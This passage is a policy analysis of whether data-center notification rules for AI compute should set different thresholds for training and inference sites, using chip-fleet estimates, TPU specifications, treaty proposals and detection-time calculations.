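There is some evidence that Colossus 1 was better suited to inference than to training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. When chips of different speeds train one model together, the fast ones finish each step early and wait for the slow ones. Separate copies of a model serving customers avoid this delay. The article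 says xAI reportedly achieved only 11% of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

Its headline concludes that the site "couldn't be used to train Grok", which is too strong even if the bank's figures are right. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent and a GB200 as 2.53, so the reported mix comes to about 250,600 H100-equivalents. The time needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would then be:

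- All the chips at 11% of rated speed: 10^26 ÷ (250,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.11) ≈ 42 days
- Only the 150,000 H100s, at 40%: 10^26 ÷ (150,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40) ≈ 20 days

At its reported efficiency, the site could therefore finish a training run at the American reporting threshold in about six weeks, or perhaps half that if the operator left out the faster chips. Mixing chips made training expensive, but a company or government that cared more about the model than the cost could still have trained there.

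Colossus 2 is used for both training and inference. According to SpaceX's listing documents, quoted by Willison (2026), Grok 5 was in training there while Anthropic rented capacity across both sites. Google also agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, starting in October 2026. The newsletter writer robonomics estimates in *SpaceX* that the two customers together have roughly 40% of the chips at Colossus 2. Either side can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice, and the same applies to the Google agreement after 2026. SpaceX could therefore take back many chips for its own training within three months, much faster than it could build a new site. Customers may also use rented chips for their own training, so knowing who rents the chips isn't enough to tell whether they are used for training or inference.

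### How companies divide their computing power

The leading developers use enough chips for inference to make this flexibility important. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with a 90% confidence interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Over the year, it split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and R&D. R&D had a larger share in 2024. If the even split still held in December, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents serving customers. That is more than eight times the American threshold, although the chips were spread over several sites.

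According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, or 60% and 40%. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, assuming that the remaining 60% of revenue paid for computing. If Anthropic's estimated fleet of 1.19 million H100-equivalents were split in the same proportions, about 470,000 would be used for inference.

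These shares may already be out of date. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and had $11.6 billion in revenue, according to Forlini. Its revenue was about ten times the 2025 quarterly average, while its computing spending was a little over three times the average. The share going to inference has probably risen, because more revenue usually means more use by customers. But higher margins or more efficient models could explain some of the gap between revenue growth and spending growth.

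"Research and development" also covers much more than training a new flagship model. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a small share of research and development computing power at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. In 2024, OpenAI used most of this computing power for experiments and other research. Its inference capacity in 2025 was therefore probably far larger than its final training runs required. A company in that position could find enough chips for a large run while still serving most of its customers, provided that enough of the chips were on a suitable network.

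### Work that belongs to both

Some work at these companies is hard to classify as either training or inference. Reinforcement learning, for example, combines generating attempts at a task with updating the model. Rao described it as "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function". How much of it is inference depends on whether one measures arithmetic operations or chip time.

A forward pass takes about 2P operations per token, where P is the number of parameters the model uses for that token. A backward pass takes about 4P. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2P operations, and training on it later takes one pass in each direction, or about 6P. If the model is trained once on every token it generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations.

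It can still account for most of the time. A model generates text one token after another, and its chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Suppose that they reach 5% of their rated speed during generation and 40% during the updates:

- Generation: 2P ÷ 0.05 = 40P
- Updates: 6P ÷ 0.40 = 15P
- Generation's share of chip time: 40 ÷ (40 + 15) ≈ 73%

The two speeds are only illustrations, and the result changes with them and with the share of attempts the developer discards. If the software trains on only one token in four, generation makes up most of the operations too, at 57%. By chip time, a site that does only reinforcement learning could qualify as an inference site, so a rule that classifies sites by their main activity would need to specify what it counts, such as operations or chip time.

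The two parts of the work can also happen in different places. *ModelLess* lends spare serving capacity to jobs that generate rollouts, the attempts used in reinforcement learning. The chips that generate rollouts never compute a gradient. If they are in a separate data center, nothing at that site changes a model's parameters, even though the training run depends on it. An operator could truthfully declare such a site as inference.

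Models also generate training data for other models. Microsoft listed this "synthetic data generation" among the stages its fleet covers. A chip generating practice problems for the next model does the same kind of computation as one answering a customer, but its output goes into training data. Developers also run their models for their own researchers. Rao said that this internal use speeds up model development, and that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by selling that capacity to customers instead.

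### Chips designed for inference

Specialized hardware could make sites harder to convert. The clearest example is the eighth generation of Google's TPU, its own family of AI chips, which the company announced in April 2026. For this generation Google designed the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Gupta and Mugazambi, who work on the chips at Google, give these specifications:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
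|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Large-scale pre-training | Generating text, serving and reasoning |
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 12.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 10.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of main memory | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Largest pod | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active |

The 8i has 80% of the 8t's peak speed but more and faster memory, which helps with generating text. Their networks differ more. Google connects 8t chips in a three-dimensional grid, which works well when each chip mainly exchanges data with its neighbors, as in much of training. It connects 8i chips so that a message between any two needs at most seven steps, compared with 16 in a grid of 1,024 chips. This suits models that send each token to whichever chips hold the relevant parameters.

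The 8i can still be used for training. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips "can run various workloads", though each is more efficient at its own workload. Google sells the 8i partly for training, describing it in Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* as "optimized for inference and reinforcement learning".

A single pod of these inference chips is a substantial training machine. Measured by speed multiplied by the number of bits, one 8i equals about 2.55 H100s, so a pod with 1,024 active chips equals about 2,600. That is more than the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. The pod's 295 TB of memory is also more than enough for the 10.7 TB in the earlier calculation. Much larger runs would need many pods to work together. Google has designed a network for this purpose that joins more than 134,000 8t chips, so a buyer training at that scale would have good reason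 to choose the 8t.

Google's two designs are unusual, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which reports that the other large cloud companies develop their own chips only for inference and buy standard ones for training. Amazon's Trainium is an exception, since Anthropic states that it both trains and runs Claude on Trainium chips. Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB200 are also used for both, as at Colossus 1. An official can therefore infer little about what a site will do from an order for any of these chips.

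A chip that could not train at all would need a more drastic design, such as one with a model's parameters fixed permanently in its circuits. It could run that model but never change it. A chip with very little memory, or one that handles only numbers too short to record the tiny adjustments training makes, could make training impractical without ruling it out. The TPU 8i has neither limitation, so "inference" describes the work that chips like it do most cheaply.

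## Whether inference capacity warrants notice in its own right

One reason for an authority to ask about inference sites is that operators can move chips between uses and might later train a model at any of them. It is less obvious whether the authority should be notified of a large site that will only ever run finished models. The answer depends on what people can do by running models in bulk and on why the authority wants the notice.

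### The case for watching only training

Training creates the abilities that worry governments. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using a threshold in FLOP to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The recommendation relies on the strong correlation between the computation used in pre-training and how well a model predicts text, although the link to skill at any single task is weaker. Relatively few companies have clusters large enough to train such models, so an authority that looks only for training sites needs to keep only a short list.

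Inference mostly serves ordinary customers, and some recent proposals for slowing AI development would increase it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts the share of its computing power used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. IFP, a Washington think tank, would also shift computing power toward inference and new applications if automated AI research became too dangerous. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, favor sparing customers' use, partly because outside access spreads both power and information about what models can do.

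Scher and colleagues focus their treaty on training because they want to stop AI development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, so that there is none to run. They admit that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference or substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control both training and inference. They add that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures".

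Limits on inference may be more intrusive to enforce than limits on training. An inspector enforcing a training limit can count operations, but one enforcing an inference limit might need to know which model is running and what people are asking it to do. A notice of a site's location and size reveals neither. Concern about intrusion is therefore a weak argument against notification, though it is a good one against controlling inference.

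### More computation per answer

A finished model can often do better if it computes for longer before answering. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times more inference on a task improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. This 1,000-fold difference in pre-training is consistent with the estimate, since four tenfold increases in inference would match between 81 and 10,000 times more pre-training.

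DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero chose moves by running its neural network thousands of times to search through possible continuations. With this search, it had an estimated rating of 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without it, the same network rated 3,055, so the difference came entirely from extra inference. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and Ord notes that extra inference helps most on tasks with objectively checkable answers, such as some kinds of mathematics and programming.

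Ord reports that the gains also often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. However, developers have been raising the level of inference at which this happens. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more computation than o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

This weakens rules that classify models by training computation, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ord would keep them, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training. He suggests regulators could add a lower threshold for models that developers have prepared for heavy inference, though this would make the rules more complicated. Erben and colleagues leave out inference by customers, because it happens downstream and the threshold applies to developers. They count inference that forms part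 of training, and accept that a combined measure could be useful in some contexts.

The reason given for leaving inference out does not apply to facilities, because the operator of an inference site is itself downstream and knows how large the site is.

A facility threshold would still miss the most worrying use of extra inference, which is to spend an enormous amount on a few dangerous tasks. Ord considers factors as high as 100,000. Suppose that a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, so that each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, and that an ordinary answer has 1,000 tokens. If the chips reach 5% of their rated speed, the calculation runs as follows:

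- Ordinary answer: 1,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP
- With 100,000 times more computation: 2 × 10^19 FLOP
- Time on 16 H100s: 2 × 10^19 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.05) ≈ 25,000 seconds, or seven hours

Someone who wants one very good answer to a dangerous question doesn't need a large site. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would monitor anything larger than 16 H100s, but a notification rule aimed at large data centers would have a far higher threshold. Preventing this kind of misuse depends on controlling access to the model.

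### Many copies at once

Large inference sites matter more for the number of tasks they can handle together. Under the same assumptions, a site of 10^20 FLOP/s, the American reporting threshold, could run about half a million streams of text at 50 tokens per second each:

- 10^20 × 0.05 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 25 million tokens per second
- 25 million ÷ 50 = 500,000 streams

The calculation ignores the computation needed to process documents and questions, so the real number would be lower. The estimate also changes in proportion to the assumed efficiency. Ord cites a higher estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it.

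Each stream can be an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Half a million agents looking for flaws in software or persuading voters could have effects that a few hundred could not, even if each were no more skilled. A developer can start all of them soon after training ends, because the chips that trained the model are then free to run it.

An operator can use the same chips to run more copies of a model or to get higher-quality work from each copy. Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times more computation, the number of copies falls by a factor of 100, in this case to 5,000. The operator can change this balance from one task to the next, so an official can't learn it from a building plan. But the site's total computing speed limits how many copies it can run at any given quality, and the operator can report that speed in advance.

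Ord argues that governments will find it harder to follow frontier models by watching only the largest data centers, because a company can spread copies of a model over many smaller ones. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each could serve about as many customers as one site with 100,000. If an authority cares about inference for its own sake, it has to add up each operator's inference capacity across all its sites instead of applying a notification rule to each site separately.

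### AI systems that do AI research

Running models can also speed up the creation of better ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of it.

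In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. It then used Claude to investigate how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model to grade the degree of automation, so it relied on its own model to judge its own work. If the grading was consistent, the rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage.

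METR, an organization that tests AI systems, used internal data to examine how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to a summary by Globaia, it concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, mainly by helping human researchers. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. An authority that monitored only the size of training runs would therefore have seen little sign of the change.

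METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low in mid-July. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold is close to the condition under which Scher and colleagues say governments would have to control inference too.

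Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* The following month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The evidence for a large effect is therefore strongest at one company, Anthropic, and outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of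 information from companies".

A single AI research project can be too small for any facility threshold to catch. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked for a total of 800 hours on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, compared with 23% for two human researchers over about a week. The computation cost roughly $18,000, less than the price of one H100. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Thousands of such projects running at once would need a great deal of inference, and usually chips for experiments as well, since testing an idea about training generally involves training something.

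A developer could run its research agents at a site that also serves customers and run the experiments elsewhere. Dean and Larsen deal with this by separating external inference, for customers, from internal inference, for the company's own use. If internal inference helps improve capabilities, they count it together with training. They also single out customer conversations that later become training data.

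Building plans show none of these distinctions, and they can change in an afternoon. An authority can learn from notice of a site how much research AI systems might do there, but it needs records of the work to find out how much they actually do.

### Limits on speed whatever the use

Some proposals avoid the problem by limiting how fast a cluster can run. *A Narrow Path* proposes a limit for all clusters, and Anthony Aguirre proposes one for inference. Scher and colleagues set no such limit on existing models at monitored sites.

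Inspectors can check a limit on speed without looking at what people ask a model. But the limit restricts harmless services as much as dangerous ones, because it is the same for a cluster running customer-support chatbots as for one running research agents. It also restrains training more than inference. A developer with ten small clusters instead of one large one would find it harder to train a model across them, but could serve customers almost as easily. Unless the rule counts all of an operator's clusters together, total inference can keep growing while every cluster stays within the limit.

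### Three purposes and the thresholds they favor

If the authority wants to enforce a cap on training, it needs to hear about any site that could break the cap before anyone could respond. It can calculate the threshold by dividing the cap by the time it needs and by the share of rated speed that a training run achieves. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, 90 days to respond and an efficiency of 40%, the result is:

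- 90 days ≈ 7.8 × 10^6 seconds
- 10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 0.40) ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 32,000 H100s

The threshold would have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the threshold would be about 11,000 H100s after one year. Inference capacity matters for this purpose only because an operator could convert the site to training. A threshold that ignores declared use therefore fits best. Sites that physically could not take part in a large training run would have a higher threshold, if an official can reliably identify them.

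Tracking a country's total capacity calls for a lower threshold and no distinction by use. OpenAI spent roughly half of its computing power on inference in 2025, so a register of training sites alone could have missed about half of the company's capacity. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners, and require chip vendors to report big sales to help complete it. Such a map goes out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continued steadily, chips from the latest 12 months would make up about 60% of all AI computing power ever sold, and chips from the latest quarter about 20%. The register would therefore need updates at least every quarter.

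An accurate total also makes it possible to check what companies say about how they use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide computing power between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures. Lifland warns that a company could evade almost any restriction by doing prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Suppose a company reports a million H100-equivalents, with 20% used for improving capabilities, and hides another 200,000 used for the same purpose. The true share is 400,000 out of 1.2 million, or 33%. A higher threshold for inference sites would give the company an obvious place to put the hidden chips.

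Inference capacity matters most when the purpose of notice is to prepare for emergencies. If a model turns out to be dangerous, or someone steals one and starts running it on rented chips, officials need to know who operates the machines and who can shut down a particular customer's work. A useful notice would therefore give an emergency contact, the kinds of customers the site will have, and the operator's ability to cut them off. Officials need this information when the site opens, so notice years before construction adds little, but the operator has to keep the details current.

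The threshold for this purpose should apply to an operator's total capacity, because a company can spread copies of a model over many sites. This threshold is harder to set than a training cap, since there is no fixed amount of inference at which a model becomes dangerous. The number of copies that officials could not safely leave running would depend on the model and could change with the next release.

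An authority with all three aims could set one low threshold for every operator and ask for more detail from larger sites. It could still ask what each site is for and use the answer to decide whom to inspect or call first, but not whether an operator must report.

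## Declared use as a ground for different thresholds

An authority that asks operators what their sites are for could use the answer to decide which notification threshold applies. Most inference sites would then never have to file anything. But an operator can truthfully declare a site for inference, decide a year later to train a model there, and finish before anyone in government knows that the site exists. How serious this is depends mainly on how long a training run takes compared with how long an authority needs to notice and stop it.

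### How a declaration would work

In the earlier example, the threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents for training sites and sites declared for both uses, and 100,000 for inference sites. A company planning a site with 60,000 H100s would have to notify the authority before building if it intended to train models there, but not if it intended only to serve customers.

Declarations can come from different parties, who know different things. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "declared" as self-reported and gives three examples: a developer reporting a large model, a data center reporting its large users and how much computing power they use, and a state reporting the large clusters on its territory. A threshold based on declared use requires a harder declaration, because the builder of a data center has to forecast what its users will do.

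An operator could declare a site's use in a single word or in detailed records. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which a data center keeps everything needed to repeat each training run, including the data, settings and saved checkpoints. They think operators could start such registries within a year, but a site that hasn't been built has no training runs to record. For a planned site, the most useful figure is probably the largest number of chips the operator might use for training at one time. That number determines how fast the site could complete a run, and an operator that declares "inference only" is declaring that the number is zero.

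Plans can change during the year or two that a large site takes to build, so the authority would want a declaration at the start and a confirmation just before opening. It would get neither for the 60,000-chip inference site, and would first learn of the site from a change-of-use notice. By then the building would be finished and full of chips, and the authority would have lost the early warning that notification is meant to provide.

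A drafter would also have to define when training begins. Cloud companies let customers fine-tune small models, so a duty triggered by any change to a model's parameters would produce constant notices. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires governments to report every training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach that threshold in 42 minutes. The same chips would need about three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a threshold at that level would exempt most small fine-tuning jobs.

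That treaty has no change-of-use notice for sites. Its 14-day notice applies only when chips move, so it doesn't cover chips that switch from inference to training in the same building. The treaty relies instead on the duty to report the training run, which inspectors from the United States and China must approve in writing, at the facility, before it starts. This works because the facility is already on the register, whatever its use.

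### What a higher threshold for inference saves

The usual reason for exempting inference sites is to limit the burden. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) applies similar reasoning when it proposes that cloud companies keep records on their customers and check what they do, but only for the few customers that build the most advanced systems.

Exempting inference operators saves little work if the threshold is high. Compliance with the Commerce Department's proposal in the Federal Register was expected to take 5,000 hours a year, which is the work of two or three full-time employees. An authority could also exempt inference operators from the follow-up questions but still require the notice, which under the proposal was only a quarterly email.

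The argument for exempting inference is stronger when the threshold is low, because many more sites would have to file. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, roughly the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. This is probably an undercount, and the industry has grown since, but many of those sites do ordinary computing and would not have to file. An international body with a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents for every use might therefore have received several hundred notices. That is manageable, given that the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, the estimate for data centers of all kinds rises to between 1,325 and 30,000, so exempting inference would save officials a lot of work.

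Companies also want to keep their plans private. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and proposed to keep it confidential. The law behind the rule forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. A higher threshold for inference would mean fewer expansion plans reach the government. But a declaration of use would reveal whether a company intends to train a new model and roughly when, which a notice of size does not. Rivals might find that more valuable than a count of chips. Separate thresholds would therefore help companies that serve models keep their plans private, but would expose more about the plans of companies that develop them.

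A security argument also supports different thresholds. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues imagine two states that believe only AI development can shift the balance of power between them. The states could agree to develop models only in large data centers with known locations, and to run finished models in data centers the size of a shipping container, which their armed forces could hide. If one state left the agreement, its development sites would be exposed to attack but much of its inference capacity would survive, so a rival would have less to gain from striking first.

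This is a good reason to treat training and inference differently, but the scheme hardly relies on declarations. Both states would inspect the hardware before a container left a shared factory, and sensors would report any tampering afterward. A container that lost contact for too long might have to return for reinspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative. It also depends on the claim that inference cannot shift the balance of power, which is harder to defend now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research.

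An exemption for inference would at least be consistent with existing law. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and the UK's code of practice for frontier AI, and finds that all three set their thresholds by training computation and do not address inference. Ansari regards this as a gap, partly because extra inference can make up for less training. The same cloud companies provide computing for both, so a government that already deals with them about training could ask about inference through the same contacts.

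### The incentive to declare inference

With two thresholds, the operator of the 60,000-chip site avoids notification by declaring that the site is for inference only. It doesn't have to lie, since it may intend to serve customers for the first year and leave open what happens next.

Penalties for false declarations would deter some operators, but the $10,000 maximum fine under the Commerce proposal was tiny for companies of this size. Prison for individuals is a more serious threat, but to use it against a false declaration, a prosecutor would have to prove what the operator intended when it filed. A change-of-use notice is easier to enforce because enforcement only requires showing that training took place without one. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of intent. Their treaty counts any AI development that breaks the limits without authorization as an attempt to build superintelligence,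 whatever the developer says it was for.

An operator can also gain training capacity while every declaration stays accurate. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* warns that customers who rent export-controlled chips through the cloud might send many small jobs to them to free their own chips for training. A developer could do the same with inference by serving its users from rented sites, all correctly declared for inference, and training on the chips it owns. The authority would see nothing wrong at the rented sites, although they made the training possible.

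### Owners who don't know their tenants' plans

Many data centers belong to companies that rent them out and sometimes build them before finding a tenant. These owners can't say much about use when they file building plans, but they learn more once the site is running. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud companies have billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware, and could probably develop ways to recognize a large training run from these. Learning details such as the training data would require access to the customer's own code and files. Executive Order 14110 relied on cloud companies to identify training by foreign customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists their ability to do this among the order's unverified technical assumptions.

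One remedy could be to require any tenant with more than a certain number of chips to declare its use to the owner, and to classify the site as both training and inference if the owner can't get an answer. Owners would then have a reason to ask. However, a general-purpose cloud site would nearly always be classified as both, because its owner wants to be able to rent to anyone. The higher threshold would mainly benefit sites with a single long-term tenant that only runs inference.

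Developers that own their data centers have no tenant to ask about intended use, and they know their own plans better than anyone. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape oversight by classing its use as internal. The same should hold for a company that declares its data center to be for inference, since these companies are the most likely to move chips from inference to training.

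### Sites with both uses

A rule that classifies a mixed site by its main use could miss large training runs. If a site has 200,000 H100s and its operator uses 51% of them for inference, the rule would treat it as an inference site, even though the remaining 98,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 30 days.

A stricter rule would count any site with substantial training as a training site. This would close the gap, but it would also cover most sites run by leading developers. DeepSeek switched chips between serving customers and research every night, so it would have had to declare both uses from the start.

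A better option is to apply the training threshold to the number of chips the operator might use for training at once. The site with 98,000 would then have to notify, and one that set aside 9,000 chips out of 90,000 would not. The rule would need to count chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning as training chips, or an operator could leave most of them out. Even then, if all 90,000 chips share a fast network, only the operator's promise limits training to 9,000 of them.

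Baker and colleagues separate the task of checking known data centers for large undeclared uses from the task of looking for data centers that nobody has declared. A higher threshold for inference moves sites from the declared group to the undeclared one. Officials may still know that a site exists, since Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But without a notice, officials would have no chip count, no contact at the company and no declared use to check.

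### Whether the authority could act in time

Suppose that an operator starts converting an inference site to training on day zero. The conversion takes time C and the training run takes time T, so the model is ready after C + T. The authority finds out after time D and needs a further time R to stop the run. It succeeds only if

C + T > D + R

A higher threshold for inference sites is therefore safe only if conversion time plus run time exceeds detection time plus response time. The run time is the computation required divided by the speed the site achieves. At 40% of rated speed, the two sizes in the earlier example give:

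- 100,000 H100s: 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- 10,000 H100s: 10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The larger site could complete 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold for models, in about three days. It would need about 29 days for 10^26 FLOP, the level at which the Commerce Department wanted training runs reported. The smaller site would take ten times as long in each case. Conversion could add weeks if the operator had to install a faster network, but very little time if the site already had one, so it is safest to assume that C is close to zero.

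Quarterly reports are too slow for a site with 100,000 H100s. Under the Commerce proposal, a company that planned six months ahead would have given plenty of warning. One that decided to train the day after the July 15 deadline would have had nothing to file until October 15, 92 days after that deadline. By then, the site could have completed three runs of 10^26 FLOP one after another, or about 31 runs of 10^25. A site with 10,000 H100s could have completed three of the smaller runs but less than a third of a 10^26 run. The bureau would have sent its first questions only after the filing, and the company would have had another 30 days to answer.

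A change-of-use notice works better because it comes before training. The table shows how many days would pass between the notice and the end of the run if the operator starts training as soon as the notice period ends.

| Site and training run | Run time alone | 14-day notice | 30-day notice | 180-day notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 17 | 33 | 183 |
| 100,000 H100s, 10^26 FLOP | 29 | 43 | 59 | 209 |
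| 10,000 H100s, 10^25 FLOP | 29 | 43 | 59 | 209 |
| 10,000 H100s, 10^26 FLOP | 293 | 307 | 323 | 473 |

If officials needed 60 days to study a notice, ask questions and issue an order, then 14 or 30 days' notice would be enough only for the smaller site's 10^26 run. Notice of 180 days would be enough for all four runs.

Such a long period would be expensive for any company that wanted to switch chips from inference to training. SpaceX can take back the chips it rents to Anthropic on 90 days' notice, and would then have to wait another three months to train on them. Many operators would avoid the delay by declaring both uses from the start and accepting the lower threshold. That may be the best argument for a long notice period. Operators that expect to train would have a reason to say so early, and a declaration of "inference only" would be more credible because it would come mostly from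 companies willing to give up the ability to switch quickly.

How much notice the rules require makes no difference if the operator never gives it. Detection then depends on the little that outsiders can see. Koopmanschap and Barten note that gradients are exchanged on a site's internal network, where outsiders cannot observe them. A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but ordinary data centers draw as much. According to Harack and colleagues, even detailed power readings from equipment inside a data center cannot yet reliably show what kind of work it is doing. If a site has never notified anyone, the authority might have to wait for a whistleblower, and the training run could easily finish first. At a site the authority already knows about, inspectors or monitoring devices might detect the change much sooner.

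Stopping the run also takes time. Harack and colleagues observe that a state checking compliance with an agreement generally wants short delays between an activity, the check and any enforcement, while the inspected state may prefer longer ones to protect its secrets. Scher and Thiergart consider cutting a data center's power already feasible. But at a converted inference site, this might also cut off customers who depend on models still running there, so officials could hesitate. Harack and colleagues also propose hardware that would ease the time pressure by encrypting the finished model, so that the operator could not use it until the other side had completed its checks and released the key. Someone would have to install that hardware beforehand, which again requires the authority to know about the site.

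Rearranging the inequality gives the largest inference site that could safely go without notice. For a run of F FLOP at a fraction u of rated speed:

largest safe speed = F ÷ (u × (D + R − C))

With u at 0.40 and C at zero, this gives:

- 92 days to detect and 30 to respond, 10^26 FLOP: about 24,000 H100s
- The same delays, 10^25 FLOP: about 2,400 H100s
- 14 days to detect and 14 to respond, 10^26 FLOP: about 104,000 H100s
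- The same delays, 10^25 FLOP: about 10,400 H100s

An inference threshold of 100,000 H100s is therefore safe against 10^26 FLOP training runs only if the authority can detect and stop such a run within about four weeks. Declared use is not a factor in the formula, so it can justify a higher threshold only when combined with a factor that is, such as a network that would take months to upgrade or monitoring that would reveal a switch to training within days.

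These limits may even be too generous. Several inference sites training a model together would finish sooner than any one of them alone. An inference site also has finished models on its machines, and improving one of those takes far less computation than training a new one. Scher and colleagues would prohibit further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before their proposed treaty. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach that limit in about seven hours, and one with 100,000 in about 42 minutes. No plausible notification rule would reveal such training in time, so enforcing a limit on modifying existing models requires continuous monitoring.

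### The chemical weapons precedent

Parts of the treaty by Scher and colleagues draw on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear safeguards system. Both cover materials and equipment with peaceful and prohibited uses, and under both, purpose matters a great deal legally but has little effect on who must report.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. The Convention therefore bans phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, as a weapon but allows it as a raw material for plastics.

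The convention's rules for declaring factories, by contrast, group chemicals into schedules by risk and set a quantity for each group. A government must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, even if all of it goes into plastics. The threshold is one tonne for thiodiglycol, which is used in inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. Governments do report what such higher-risk chemicals are for, but a peaceful purpose doesn't raise the threshold.

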